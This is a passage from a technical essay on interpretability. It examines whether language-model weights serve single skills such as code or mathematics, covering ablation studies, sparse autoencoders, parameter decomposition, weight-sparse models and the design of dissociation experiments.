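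For one of its contrast lists, the study dropped the mathematics, science and computer science questions from MMLU. Otherwise, weights used for calculation could appear on the contrast list and be removed from the mathematics list. This makes sense for a study of mathematics, but it also drops the few questions that might have excluded weights used for code from that list.

### Why selection methods disagree

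Han and colleagues found that tasks in different domains shared only about 6% of their important neurons. MathNeuro's lists of important weights suggest far more sharing. In Llama 3.2 1B, Christ and colleagues took the top 15% of weights in each layer for mathematics and removed those that were also top weights for reading. This left less than 2% of the model's weights, so more than four-fifths of the top weights for mathematics were also on the reading list.

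Part of the gap arises because Han and colleagues listed only the top 0.1% and counted neurons instead of weights. But the two methods also measure different things. Han and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical prompts, called minimal pairs, so a neuron that behaves the same way on both prompts scores zero. Wanda scores whole texts, so a neuron's constant activity counts in full.

Suppose that three neurons have these activations at the equals sign (the figures are invented):

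| What the neuron does | "86 + 15 =" | "86 + 16 =" | Difference | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on all text | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Marks the text as addition | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Fires if the answer ends in 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the weights applied to these neurons' outputs are equally large, Wanda ranks the three in the order listed, highest first. Comparing the minimal pair reveals only the last one, because the comparison cancels whatever both prompts use, including the neuron that fires on all text. This makes the two tasks look more separate than they are.

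The neuron that marks addition disappears as well, even though a program and a word problem might both depend on it. A different pair, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 − 15 =", would reveal it because the prompts differ in the operation. But no pair of prompts about arithmetic will reveal a neuron that fires equally on all text. Wanda will find that neuron on any text, but its score doesn't show whether the model uses the activation.

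The gradient-based score in the Coding Spot study accounts for the model's output, but like Wanda, it scores whole texts and uses no second prompt to cancel what those texts have in common. It also uses no contrast list. Of the three approaches, it is therefore the most likely to leave general-purpose weights in a set chosen for code.

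## Dividing a network into parts other than neurons and weights

In the two-by-two layer, a change of coordinates turned four weights that each served two mechanisms into two weights that each served one. The layer itself did not change. This suggests that whether a network is polysemantic depends on how it is divided into parts.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply this reasoning to whole networks. They argue that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary, and that its parts are polysemantic. They therefore look for a division in which each part performs one function.

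Someone could claim to divide a network into parts with one job each by inventing a separate part for every sentence in the training text, where each part reproduces the network's output on that sentence alone. Together, these parts would only be a list of inputs and outputs. Whether a network has parts with one job each is therefore a useful question only if there are rules for dividing it.

### Features found in activations

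A sparse autoencoder divides a model's activations. It is a separate network with two layers. The first computes a strength $f_i$ for each of many features, and the second rebuilds the activation vector $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

If the directions have length 1, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

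The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder uses only a few for each token.

This penalty can also split features. Suppose a model has one feature along each of two coordinate axes, and the two often occur together as $(3, 4)$. Rebuilding this vector from the two features incurs a penalty of $(3 + 4)\lambda = 7\lambda$. A new feature pointing along $(0.6, 0.8)$ rebuilds it with a strength of 5, for a penalty of only $5\lambda$. An autoencoder with spare capacity can therefore reduce its penalty by adding the new feature, even if the model has no separate mechanism for it.

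Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to it in images, although the autoencoders had trained only on text. The autoencoders' reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features match the model's computations.

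Even a perfect autoencoder would not identify the weights that produce a feature, because a direction in the residual stream has no weights of its own. If a feature is active on both code and mathematics, the model could still use one set of weights to produce it in programs and another to produce it in equations. Transcoders come closer to describing the computation because they approximate an MLP block, but they are also separate networks with their own weights.

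### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition divides the weights directly. Braun and colleagues treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers. They train a set of components, each a list of the same length, to meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
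- Each component spans as few directions and layers as possible.

If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold the weights for that fact, however many neurons and layers they span. Removing the component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, repeats two steps. It first uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the sum of the $k$ components with the largest estimates, and adjusts those components to bring the output closer to the original network's. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but it was impractical for language models because each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to guess $k$ in advance, and gradient estimates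 of a component's effect can be wrong.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use much smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\mathsf T}$$

For an input $x$, a subcomponent measures the input along the direction $V_c$ and adds $(V_c \cdot x)\,U_c$ to the output. In a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, describing one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms whose directions overlap.

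The new method also replaces the gradient estimates with a test of removal. Small trained networks predict a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. At 0 it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, and at 1 it has to stay. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $g_c = 0.2$ and $r_c = 0.5$, for example, the subcomponent runs at 60% of its strength. The training loss rises if the output differs from the original, and also if the importances are high. A subcomponent should therefore end up with a high importance only if weakening it would change the output.

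Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried this method on GPT-2 with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP block were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's subcomponents made the model much less likely to predict his sport and hardly affected the other sentence. But with only two sentences to compare, a subcomponent can easily look more specific than it is, and the one for "Woods" might also respond to forests.

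### Removing unneeded pieces in any combination

Random factors test typical combinations of removals and can miss rare, harmful ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversarial search for the worst case. An optimiser adjusts the numbers $r_c$ to change the output as much as possible, and training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to limit that change. A leftover component holds the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. Its importance is always zero, so the optimiser can remove it too.

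The model's output should stay about the same whichever unneeded pieces one removes, wholly or partly. This requirement discourages splitting one mechanism into many. Suppose a mechanism passes every two-dimensional vector through unchanged. A sound division has two subcomponents, one for each coordinate. A spurious division could instead have a subcomponent for each of three common inputs: A for $(1, 0)$, B for $(0, 1)$ and C for $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each returns its own input exactly. A and B together already pass everything through, so the leftover component has to be $-C$ for all the components to sum to the original mechanism.

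On the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, the spurious division seems more economical, because it needs only C while the sound one needs both of its subcomponents. Its output depends on which unneeded pieces are present:

| Pieces present | Output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| C | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | yes |
| A, B, C and the leftover | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | yes |
| A and C | $(1.2, 0.8)$ | no |
| A, B and C | $(1.2, 1.6)$ | no |

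Removing all or none of the unneeded pieces gives the right output, but removing only some of them gives the wrong one. The sound division gives the right output in every test. On the input $(1, 0)$, for example, its subcomponent for the second coordinate adds nothing at any strength. A sparse autoencoder is never tested this way, because its training leaves inactive features at zero.

### A language model in 38,912 pieces

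Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at any one token position. The loss shows how well different selections of subcomponents predict text:

| What runs | Loss |
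|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

At a loss of 2.94, the probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower, on average, than in the original model. The original model reached that loss after 12% of its training, and a loss of 3.02 after 8%. The sparse versions therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose an improvement that took most of the training. If a skill such as arithmetic develops late, a decomposition of this quality could miss part of it.

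The method seems to avoid splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran four decompositions, with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents available. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

To test whether each subcomponent responds to one kind of input, researchers showed a language model several passages on which the subcomponent mattered and one on which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, one block at a time, and better than transcoders trained to preserve the whole model's output. These results ignore importances below 0.1, and without that cutoff the subcomponents scored much worse. The test also covers only what activates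 a subcomponent, not what it does.

Another comparison helps show whether the parts match the model's own computation. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders trained to preserve the model's output. Each transcoder received the original model's activations in the first condition, and activations already altered by the earlier transcoders in the second. Transcoders trained for the first condition raised the loss by as little as 0.18 in that condition, but by 2.9 to 3.5 in the second. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both. The best transcoders were more accurate in the condition they were trained for, but the subcomponents were more consistent across conditions, as one would expect of parts of the original weights.

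Subcomponents can also cross the boundaries between a network's built-in units. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and researchers often credit a single head with attending to the previous token. In this model, one pair of subcomponents spread across several heads produced much of that attention. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended substantially to them. Removing only the best-known head would therefore have removed only part of the mechanism.

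Because subcomponents consist of the model's own weights, researchers can edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the writing direction of a subcomponent that helps to complete emoticons, which made the model more likely to write "o" after a colon. They had picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

### When unneeded pieces turn out to matter

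For a harder test, Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimiser search longer for damaging removals. It could remove only subcomponents that the method had marked as unneeded, in whole or in part. It also had to make the same choices for 128 passages at once, so it could not exploit the peculiarities of one passage. They measured the divergence between the original predictions and the damaged ones, which is zero if the two are identical:

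| Steps of the search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model expects become about 2.3 times less likely on average. At 25.3, they become about 90 billion times less likely, so the model no longer works. The importances are therefore a fair guide to the effect of removing unneeded pieces at random, but they do not hold for every combination.

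Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In superposition, inactive mechanisms add small errors that mostly cancel, like the interference weights in the tiny transformer. If 100 inactive mechanisms each add 0.01 or $-0.01$ at random, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. An optimiser that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of about 0.5, although no mechanism matters on its own. But Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better decomposition could withstand much longer searches, so they do not treat the collapse as harmless.

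They suggest judging a decomposition by the removals people actually want to make. Someone who removes the subcomponents that matter for biology isn't searching for the most harmful combination, but the removal isn't random either, because subcomponents for the same subject may share errors. The experimenter would still have to test the model on unrelated text afterwards.

### Whether the pieces belong to the network

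A subcomponent can be polysemantic too. If two mechanisms read along different directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ but write along the same direction $u$, their sum has rank one:

$$u r_1^{\mathsf T} + u r_2^{\mathsf T} = u\,(r_1 + r_2)^{\mathsf T}$$

A single subcomponent can therefore take part in two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where certain subcomponents seemed to take part in one computation when the input pointed along the reading direction and an unrelated one when it pointed the opposite way.

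They added a penalty to discourage this. If importances are either 0 or 1, a subcomponent that matters at $s$ token positions adds a penalty proportional to $s \log_2(1+s)$. One that matters at 100 positions adds 666, while two that matter at 50 positions each add 567 together. Splitting a subcomponent therefore lowers the penalty if its two halves matter at different positions. When the penalty was too weak, the method tended to produce fewer and more polysemantic subcomponents, so how polysemantic the parts are depends partly on how strong the researchers make the penalty.

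The division may also depend on chance. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average similarity was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, where 1 means identical. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13, while transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it possible that a network has many equally good divisions. If so, a subcomponent with one clear job in one run might have no counterpart in another.

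Some skills would still share parts under any sound division of the network. If a model has only one mechanism for adding numbers, programming and mathematics must both use it, however the network is divided. A better division can separate jobs only if they share weights because their directions overlap or because the coordinates are rotated. Parameter decomposition could therefore help explain why the weights that Kim and colleagues removed affected both skills.

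### An experiment on code and mathematics

The decomposed model is too small to test this, because a four-layer model with 67 million weights cannot solve the problems in HumanEval or GSM8K. Decomposing a larger model will take a lot of compute. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the decomposed model.

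With a large enough model, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Decompose the model using text that includes programs, worked mathematics and ordinary prose.
2. Run it on programming problems, mathematics problems and a contrast task with long answers, such as summarising articles. Record which subcomponents matter at each token.
3. Sort the subcomponents into those that matter only for code, only for mathematics, for both but not for summaries, and for all three.
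4. Remove each group in turn and score the model on new problems. For comparison, remove random groups that are equally large and matter equally often.

The explanations for the joint damage predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Superposition, or mixing without it | Removing the code-only group ruins programming and spares mathematics |
| Shared computation | Removing the group for code and mathematics ruins both and spares summaries |
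| General-purpose weights | Removing the group for all three tasks ruins everything, and the other groups matter much less |

More than one of these results could occur, because a model may have all three kinds of sharing. A subcomponent in the group for both skills might hold two unrelated mechanisms. To check, the experimenter could repeat the decomposition with a stronger penalty on frequent use. If the subcomponent split into one for closing brackets in programs and one for adding prices, the two skills would not share an operation in that subcomponent. Repeating the decomposition from several random starting points would show whether the groups are stable.

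The experimenter could also use the decomposition to analyze the original cut of 200,000 weights. Setting a weight to zero damages every subcomponent that contributes to it. The experimenter could add up the damage to each subcomponent across all the deleted weights to see whether the cut mainly damaged subcomponents used for code, for both skills or for everything.

### Training networks to have cleaner parts

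Researchers can also train a network whose ordinary parts are easier to separate, rather than dividing a finished one. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of internal units, called a circuit, that could do the task without the rest of the network. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance, so the model relied on those units for the task.

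Smaller circuits are less likely to overlap by chance. In a hypothetical network of 100,000 units, two tasks that each use 1,600 units chosen at random will share about 26 on average. If each uses only 100 units, they will share an average of 0.1. A large overlap between small circuits for code and mathematics would therefore be better evidence of a shared computation.

Sparsity also makes single weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But it notes that an explanation may hold for only one kind of text, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

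A sparse model is weaker or less efficient than a dense one. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero, a matrix needs 100 times as many entries to keep the same number of nonzero weights, and ordinary hardware processes the zeros as well. Findings about the sparse model also don't automatically apply to the dense models that people use. OpenAI's researchers tried to connect the two with "bridges", which are linear maps trained to convert a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. With these bridges, a mixture of layers from both models can still predict text. This shows that the activations of one model can be converted into those of the other, but the dense model could still produce its activations with weights that serve many purposes.

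AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) instead train a model with experts that specialise in different kinds of reasoning. The drawback is that the researchers choose the kinds. If they assign code and mathematics to the same expert, removing it will probably harm both skills, even if they share no operations. If they use two experts, each might learn its own way to add numbers, although an ordinary model would use one mechanism for both.

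## What "single-purpose" means and how to test for it

Christ and colleagues called a set of weights "math-specific" after comparing mathematics with reading, but they never tested code. The label held for the skills they compared but may be wrong for others. Any claim that part of a network has only one purpose applies only to the skills compared, so a definition of "single-purpose" has to specify those skills.

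### A definition that depends on five choices

Let $\Delta_k$ be the number of points by which the model's score on skill $k$ falls when an experimenter disables a component. The component is single-purpose for skill 1 if

$$\Delta_1 \ge \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\Delta_k| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other skill } k \text{ in the range}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest drop that counts as harm, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that counts as no effect. The second condition uses absolute values because a component also affects a skill if removing it improves that skill. With $\delta = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 5$, a component is single-purpose for programming if removing it lowers the programming score by 40 points and the mathematics score by 3, but not if the mathematics score falls by 8.

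The verdict depends on five choices:

| Choice | How it can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Unit | A set with two weights for code and two for mathematics serves both skills, though each weight serves only one. |
| Range of skills | Weights that affect mathematics but not reading may turn out to affect code. |
| Inputs | A neuron for closing brackets looks specific to code if the only other texts are novels, but not if they include chemistry papers. |
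| Intervention | In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues did much more damage to formal-reasoning tasks by swapping in other activations than by using zeros. |
| Tolerance | A loss of 6 points is an effect if $\varepsilon = 5$ and no effect if $\varepsilon = 10$. |

The second condition covers every other skill in the range, so one counterexample refutes the claim. If removing a supposed programming component also ruins the recipes the model writes, the component isn't single-purpose, however many other skills survive. Successful tests can't prove the claim for all skills and inputs, because the next test might fail.

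Tests on random excerpts can miss errors that appear only on rare inputs. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose description also includes "2001". OpenAI's scoring method could expose the error only if at least one of its five random excerpts contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 random excerpts.

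Looking for likely counterexamples takes much less work. Huang and colleagues had a language model write 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that made the neuron fire but did not fit the description. Among these high-scoring descriptions, the original score barely correlated with the result on this stricter test (−0.1).

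### How large an effect a test can miss

HumanEval has only 164 problems. If a model solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{164}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 7.7 points in either direction, if we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones. For GSM8K, with 1,319 test problems, the margin at the same score is 2.7 points.

Testing the model on the same problems before and after the ablation gives a more precise measure of the change in score, because only problems whose outcome changes add to the uncertainty. If, out of $n$ problems, the model newly fails $b$ and newly solves $c$, the 95% margin of error for the change is roughly $1.96\sqrt{b+c}/n$ when $b$ and $c$ are similar.

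Suppose an ablation makes the model lose ten HumanEval problems and gain ten others. The score stays the same, but the margin of error is 5.3 points, so the true loss could be slightly more than 5 points. An experimenter with a tolerance of 5 points could not claim that the ablation had no effect. With 1,200 problems and the same share of changed outcomes, the margin would shrink to 2 points, small enough to make that claim. A report of "no effect" should therefore include a bound, such as "no loss above 6 points".

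Chance can also produce false counterexamples. If an experimenter tests 20 skills that the ablation leaves unharmed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average one skill will appear harmed. A counterexample should therefore count as a refutation only if it appears again on new problems.

### Choosing the weights and the tasks

Experimenters should choose the weights on one dataset and test them on another. Among billions of weights, some will score highly only because of quirks in the chosen examples, and testing on the same examples would hide this. Naganna and colleagues used separate prompts for the two steps. A stricter test also changes the type of problem, for example by choosing the weights on Java programs and testing them on Python.

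The tasks should separate programming and mathematics from the operations they have in common:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Code without arithmetic | Predict the output of a Python function that swaps the words "open" and "shut" |
| Mathematics without code | Decide whether a conclusion about squares and rectangles follows from two premises |
| Arithmetic in both | Add 12 and 8 in a line of Python and in a word problem |
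| Unrelated tasks | Summarise a news article or retell a long story in order |

Each group needs both short and long answers, so that the experimenter can tell a lost skill from small errors that build up over a long answer.

### Comparing with weights of the same size

Removing any large set of weights does some damage, so the experimenter also has to remove random sets for comparison. Each random set should have as many weights in each layer as the chosen set, with similar magnitudes.

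Importance scores tend to favour large weights, so the chosen weights may seem special only because they are large. If the chosen set has 200,000 weights of size 0.05, and a typical weight in the model has size 0.01, the sum of the squared weights is 500 for the chosen set but only 20 for a random set of 200,000 typical weights. Removing the random set is therefore a much smaller change to the model's weights.

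To build a comparison set with matching sizes, the experimenter can sort the weights of each matrix into narrow size ranges and, for each chosen weight, pick a random one from the same range. Nineteen such sets are enough for a simple test. If the chosen set were no different from them, it would have a one in 20 chance of doing more damage than all 19. The matching can fail for super weights, because a matrix may contain no other weight of similar size.

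Huang and colleagues found that neurons can seem to have a causal role until one compares them with random neurons. They ranked GPT-2 XL's neurons by how well each neuron's description matched a concept, such as numbers, verbs or places. They then copied the top-ranked neurons' activations from one prompt to another, for example between prompts asking for the capitals of two countries, and counted how often the model gave the first prompt's answer.

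Copying more neurons worked more often, but on most tasks random neurons worked about as well as those chosen by their descriptions. The descriptions did better than chance only for numbers. A simpler ranking, based on how strongly each neuron fired on words for the concept, worked much better than either. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

Shilov and colleagues later searched for neurons that matter together, rather than neurons that match a description, and found small groups with clear effects. The 2023 failures may therefore have come more from the descriptions, or from testing neurons one at a time, than from neurons in general.

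### Varying the kind and strength of ablation

An effect that appears under only one kind of ablation may come from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component. For neurons, the experimenter can compare the effects of replacing activations with zeros, averages and activations from other prompts. For weights, the experimenter can shrink them gradually, to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their original size.

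Shrinking the weights gradually also shows whether two skills fail together. Suppose programming gets steadily worse as the weights shrink, while mathematics holds up until they reach 25% of their original size and then collapses along with summaries and stories. Zeroing the weights would ruin both skills, but mathematics would probably fail as part of a general breakdown.

A neuron's strongest activations can also be misleading about what it does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4.0 on closing brackets, which make up 0.1% of tokens, and 0.3 on another 10% of tokens in all kinds of text. A list of its strongest activations would contain only brackets. But over 1,000 tokens, the brackets contribute $1 \times 4.0 = 4$ to its total activation and the other tokens contribute $100 \times 0.3 = 30$. The experimenter should therefore run two separate ablations, one only where the neuron's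 activation is above 1 and the other only where it is below 1. If the second makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose, the neuron has a use that its strongest activations don't reveal.

### Double dissociation

Suppose removing a set of weights ruins a model's ability to do mathematics but not its ability to summarize. Mathematics may be the only one of the two skills that depends on those weights. But both may depend on them, with mathematics failing first because it takes fewer errors to spoil a solution than a summary.

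A double dissociation helps decide between these explanations. It requires two sets of weights, where removing set A harms mathematics but not summaries, and removing set B does the reverse. If mathematics were just the more fragile skill, removing set B should have harmed it too.

Han and colleagues found this pattern for language and formal reasoning. When they disrupted the neurons important for one language task, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks outside language. Disrupting neurons for formal reasoning lowered performance on formal tasks much more than on others. Models with disrupted language neurons made grammatical errors in their written answers but mostly reasoned as before, while models with disrupted physical reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

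These experiments don't separate programming from mathematics, because Han and colleagues counted both as formal reasoning. Separating them would require one set of weights whose removal ruins performance on programs that involve no arithmetic but spares performance on word problems, and another set whose removal does the reverse. Even then, both skills could use the same mechanism for addition while each also had weights of its own.

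### Dividing the set and swapping activations

To test whether different weights in a set serve different skills, the experimenter can score them again on mathematical text, as suggested earlier for the Coding Spot, use the scores to divide the set in two, and remove each part separately. But removing one part may have no effect if the other can do the same work, so the experimenter should also remove the whole set, restore one part at a time and see which skills return.

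If the same part serves both skills, copying activations from one task to the other can test whether it does the same job in each. Naganna and colleagues did this between formats, but some of their repairs may have just copied a finished answer. A stricter test would copy only the activations that carry the first number, for example from a program that adds 31 and 16 into a word problem that adds 23 and 45. If the model then answers 76 (31 + 45), it must have done a new calculation, because 76 is not the answer to either problem.

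A scattered set of weights has no activations of its own to copy, so the experimenter can instead run each layer with and without those weights, record the difference in the layer's output, and insert that difference into a run on another problem.

### When other parts of the network compensate

Removing a component may change little because later parts of the network make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-weight language model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given player plays. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block with its output on other prompts, then measured how later blocks' contributions to the model's preferred answer changed.

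Disabling an attention block often made a later attention block contribute more to the model's preferred answer. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower that answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Suppose an attention block adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer. When an experimenter removes it, a later attention block adds 0.8 more than before, and an MLP block that used to subtract 1.0 subtracts only 0.4. The final score falls by $2.0 - 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.6$. The 2.0 is the block's direct effect and the 0.6 is its total effect. Ordinary ablation measures only the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter removes the block but holds the outputs of all later blocks at their values in the intact model.

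Removing a component to test what it does can make it look single-purpose when it isn't. If later layers make up for its loss in mathematics but not in programming, it will seem to serve only programming. To check for this, the experimenter can compare the component's direct effects on both skills, or remove it together with the parts that compensated for it.

It is unclear how far this result applies to small sets of weights. McGrath and colleagues tested whole blocks in one model, and only on recalling facts. The model's training did not switch parts off at random, so they could rule out such training as the reason it coped with missing parts.

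Layers also counteract one another even when nothing has been removed from the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. If two contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. They report that a layer adjusts this correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution.

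This complicates the measurement of direct effects. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to a score and the next layer normally cancels 0.4 of it. If the experimenter removes the component but holds the next layer's output fixed, that layer still subtracts 0.4, and the score falls by 2.0. The direct effect is therefore 2.0, although the component and the correction together added only 1.6.

Corrections were more common on numbers, brackets and line breaks than on ordinary words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered 12.4 corrections on average, and the word "sustainability" triggered 7.6. Programs and calculations contain many numbers, brackets and line breaks, so compensation may differ between these tasks and prose. The experimenter should check for it separately in each task group.

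### From results to explanations

Together, the tests can favour one of the four explanations for joint damage, but several patterns remain ambiguous:

| Result | Explanation it favours | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic suffers in both programs and word problems, and the other tasks do not | Shared computation | The weights may only help to write numbers |
| All four groups suffer much more than after matched random cuts | General-purpose weights | A few extreme weights may do all the damage |
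| All four groups suffer about as much as after matched random cuts | None | The chosen weights may have no special role |
| Programming and mathematics suffer even without arithmetic, and unrelated tasks do not | Ambiguous | The weights may have two unrelated jobs, or both skills may need another operation, such as tracking variables |
| One part of the set harms only programming and the other only mathematics | None for the set as a whole | Each part may still have several uses within its skill |
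| Subtracting one mechanism from the weights harms one skill, but zeroing the same weights harms both | Superposition or mixing without it | The mechanisms' directions may or may not overlap |

Zeroing weights cannot show whether mixing involves superposition. To find out, the experimenter has to estimate which directions the mechanisms use and how much those directions overlap. These estimates depend on the method, so the answer may remain uncertain even when every ablation gives a clear result.

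### A worked example

Suppose that an experimenter has chosen a set of weights for its importance to programming, and divides it into part A, which also matters for mathematical text, and part B, which does not. Each task group has 1,200 problems, a loss of 20 points counts as harm, and the tolerance is 5 points. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the model completes successfully:

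| Weights removed | Code without arithmetic | Mathematics without code | Sums in programs | Sums in word problems | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| Matched random sets (average) | 79 | 69 | 88 | 89 | 74 |
| Whole set | 53 | 66 | 12 | 24 | 73 |
| Part A | 78 | 67 | 25 | 26 | 74 |
| Part B | 55 | 69 | 66 | 88 | 74 |

Removing the whole set makes the model worse at writing programs and doing sums but hardly affects its summaries, so the weights are not general-purpose. If the experimenter didn't divide the set into parts, they might conclude that the weights have two unrelated jobs.

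Removing part A harms performance on sums in both formats and lowers the other scores by at most 3 points. The margin of error is 2 points, so the true loss on those other tasks is unlikely to exceed 5. Removing part B harms performance on programs, with or without sums, but barely affects sums in word problems. The two removals therefore show a double dissociation between programs without arithmetic and sums in word problems.

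The experimenter next copies the first number from programs into word problems, using only part A's effect on the activations. The model answers with the new sum in 70% of cases, compared with 1% when the experimenter uses matched random weights instead of part A. This suggests that part A does the same computation for both tasks.

To check whether later layers compensate for the loss of part B, the experimenter removes it while holding those layers fixed. The score of the right answer falls by 2.1 in programs and by 0.1 in word problems, so there is no sign of compensation in mathematics. Part B now counts as single-purpose for programming, relative to these tasks, zero ablation and a tolerance of 5 points.

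A colleague then asks the model to write recipes as nested lists. Removing part B lowers the success rate from 82% to 60%, and a second batch of recipes gives the same result. So part B is not single-purpose for programming. It may keep track of nesting, which the experimenter could test on outlines, legal clauses and sentences with several layers of brackets.

### Do language and arithmetic use separate circuits?

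Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested for such a separation in five models with about two to eight billion weights. The question comes partly from brain research. They cite Varley and colleagues (2005), who found that some patients with a severe loss of grammar could still do arithmetic, even with nested operations. A double dissociation would also require patients who had lost arithmetic but kept their grammar.

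Kisako and colleagues used ten tasks, with 500 pairs of prompts for each. The arithmetic tasks included calculations such as 2 × 12 + 3, written in digits or in words. The language tasks included choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she", and naming a word's category. For each task, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, and called the top 2.5% of connections the task's circuit.

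To test a circuit on another task, they kept its connections intact and gave all the others the values they had on a prompt with a different answer. They then computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{other}}}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the other prompt's answer. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the intact model's preference, and 0 means that it restores none of it. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B:

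| Circuit found on | Arithmetic | "Is" or "are" | "He" or "she" | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit did almost nothing for the language tasks. On arithmetic written in words, it worked nearly as well as the circuit found on that task (0.53 against 0.57), so the separation was not simply between digits and words. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits.

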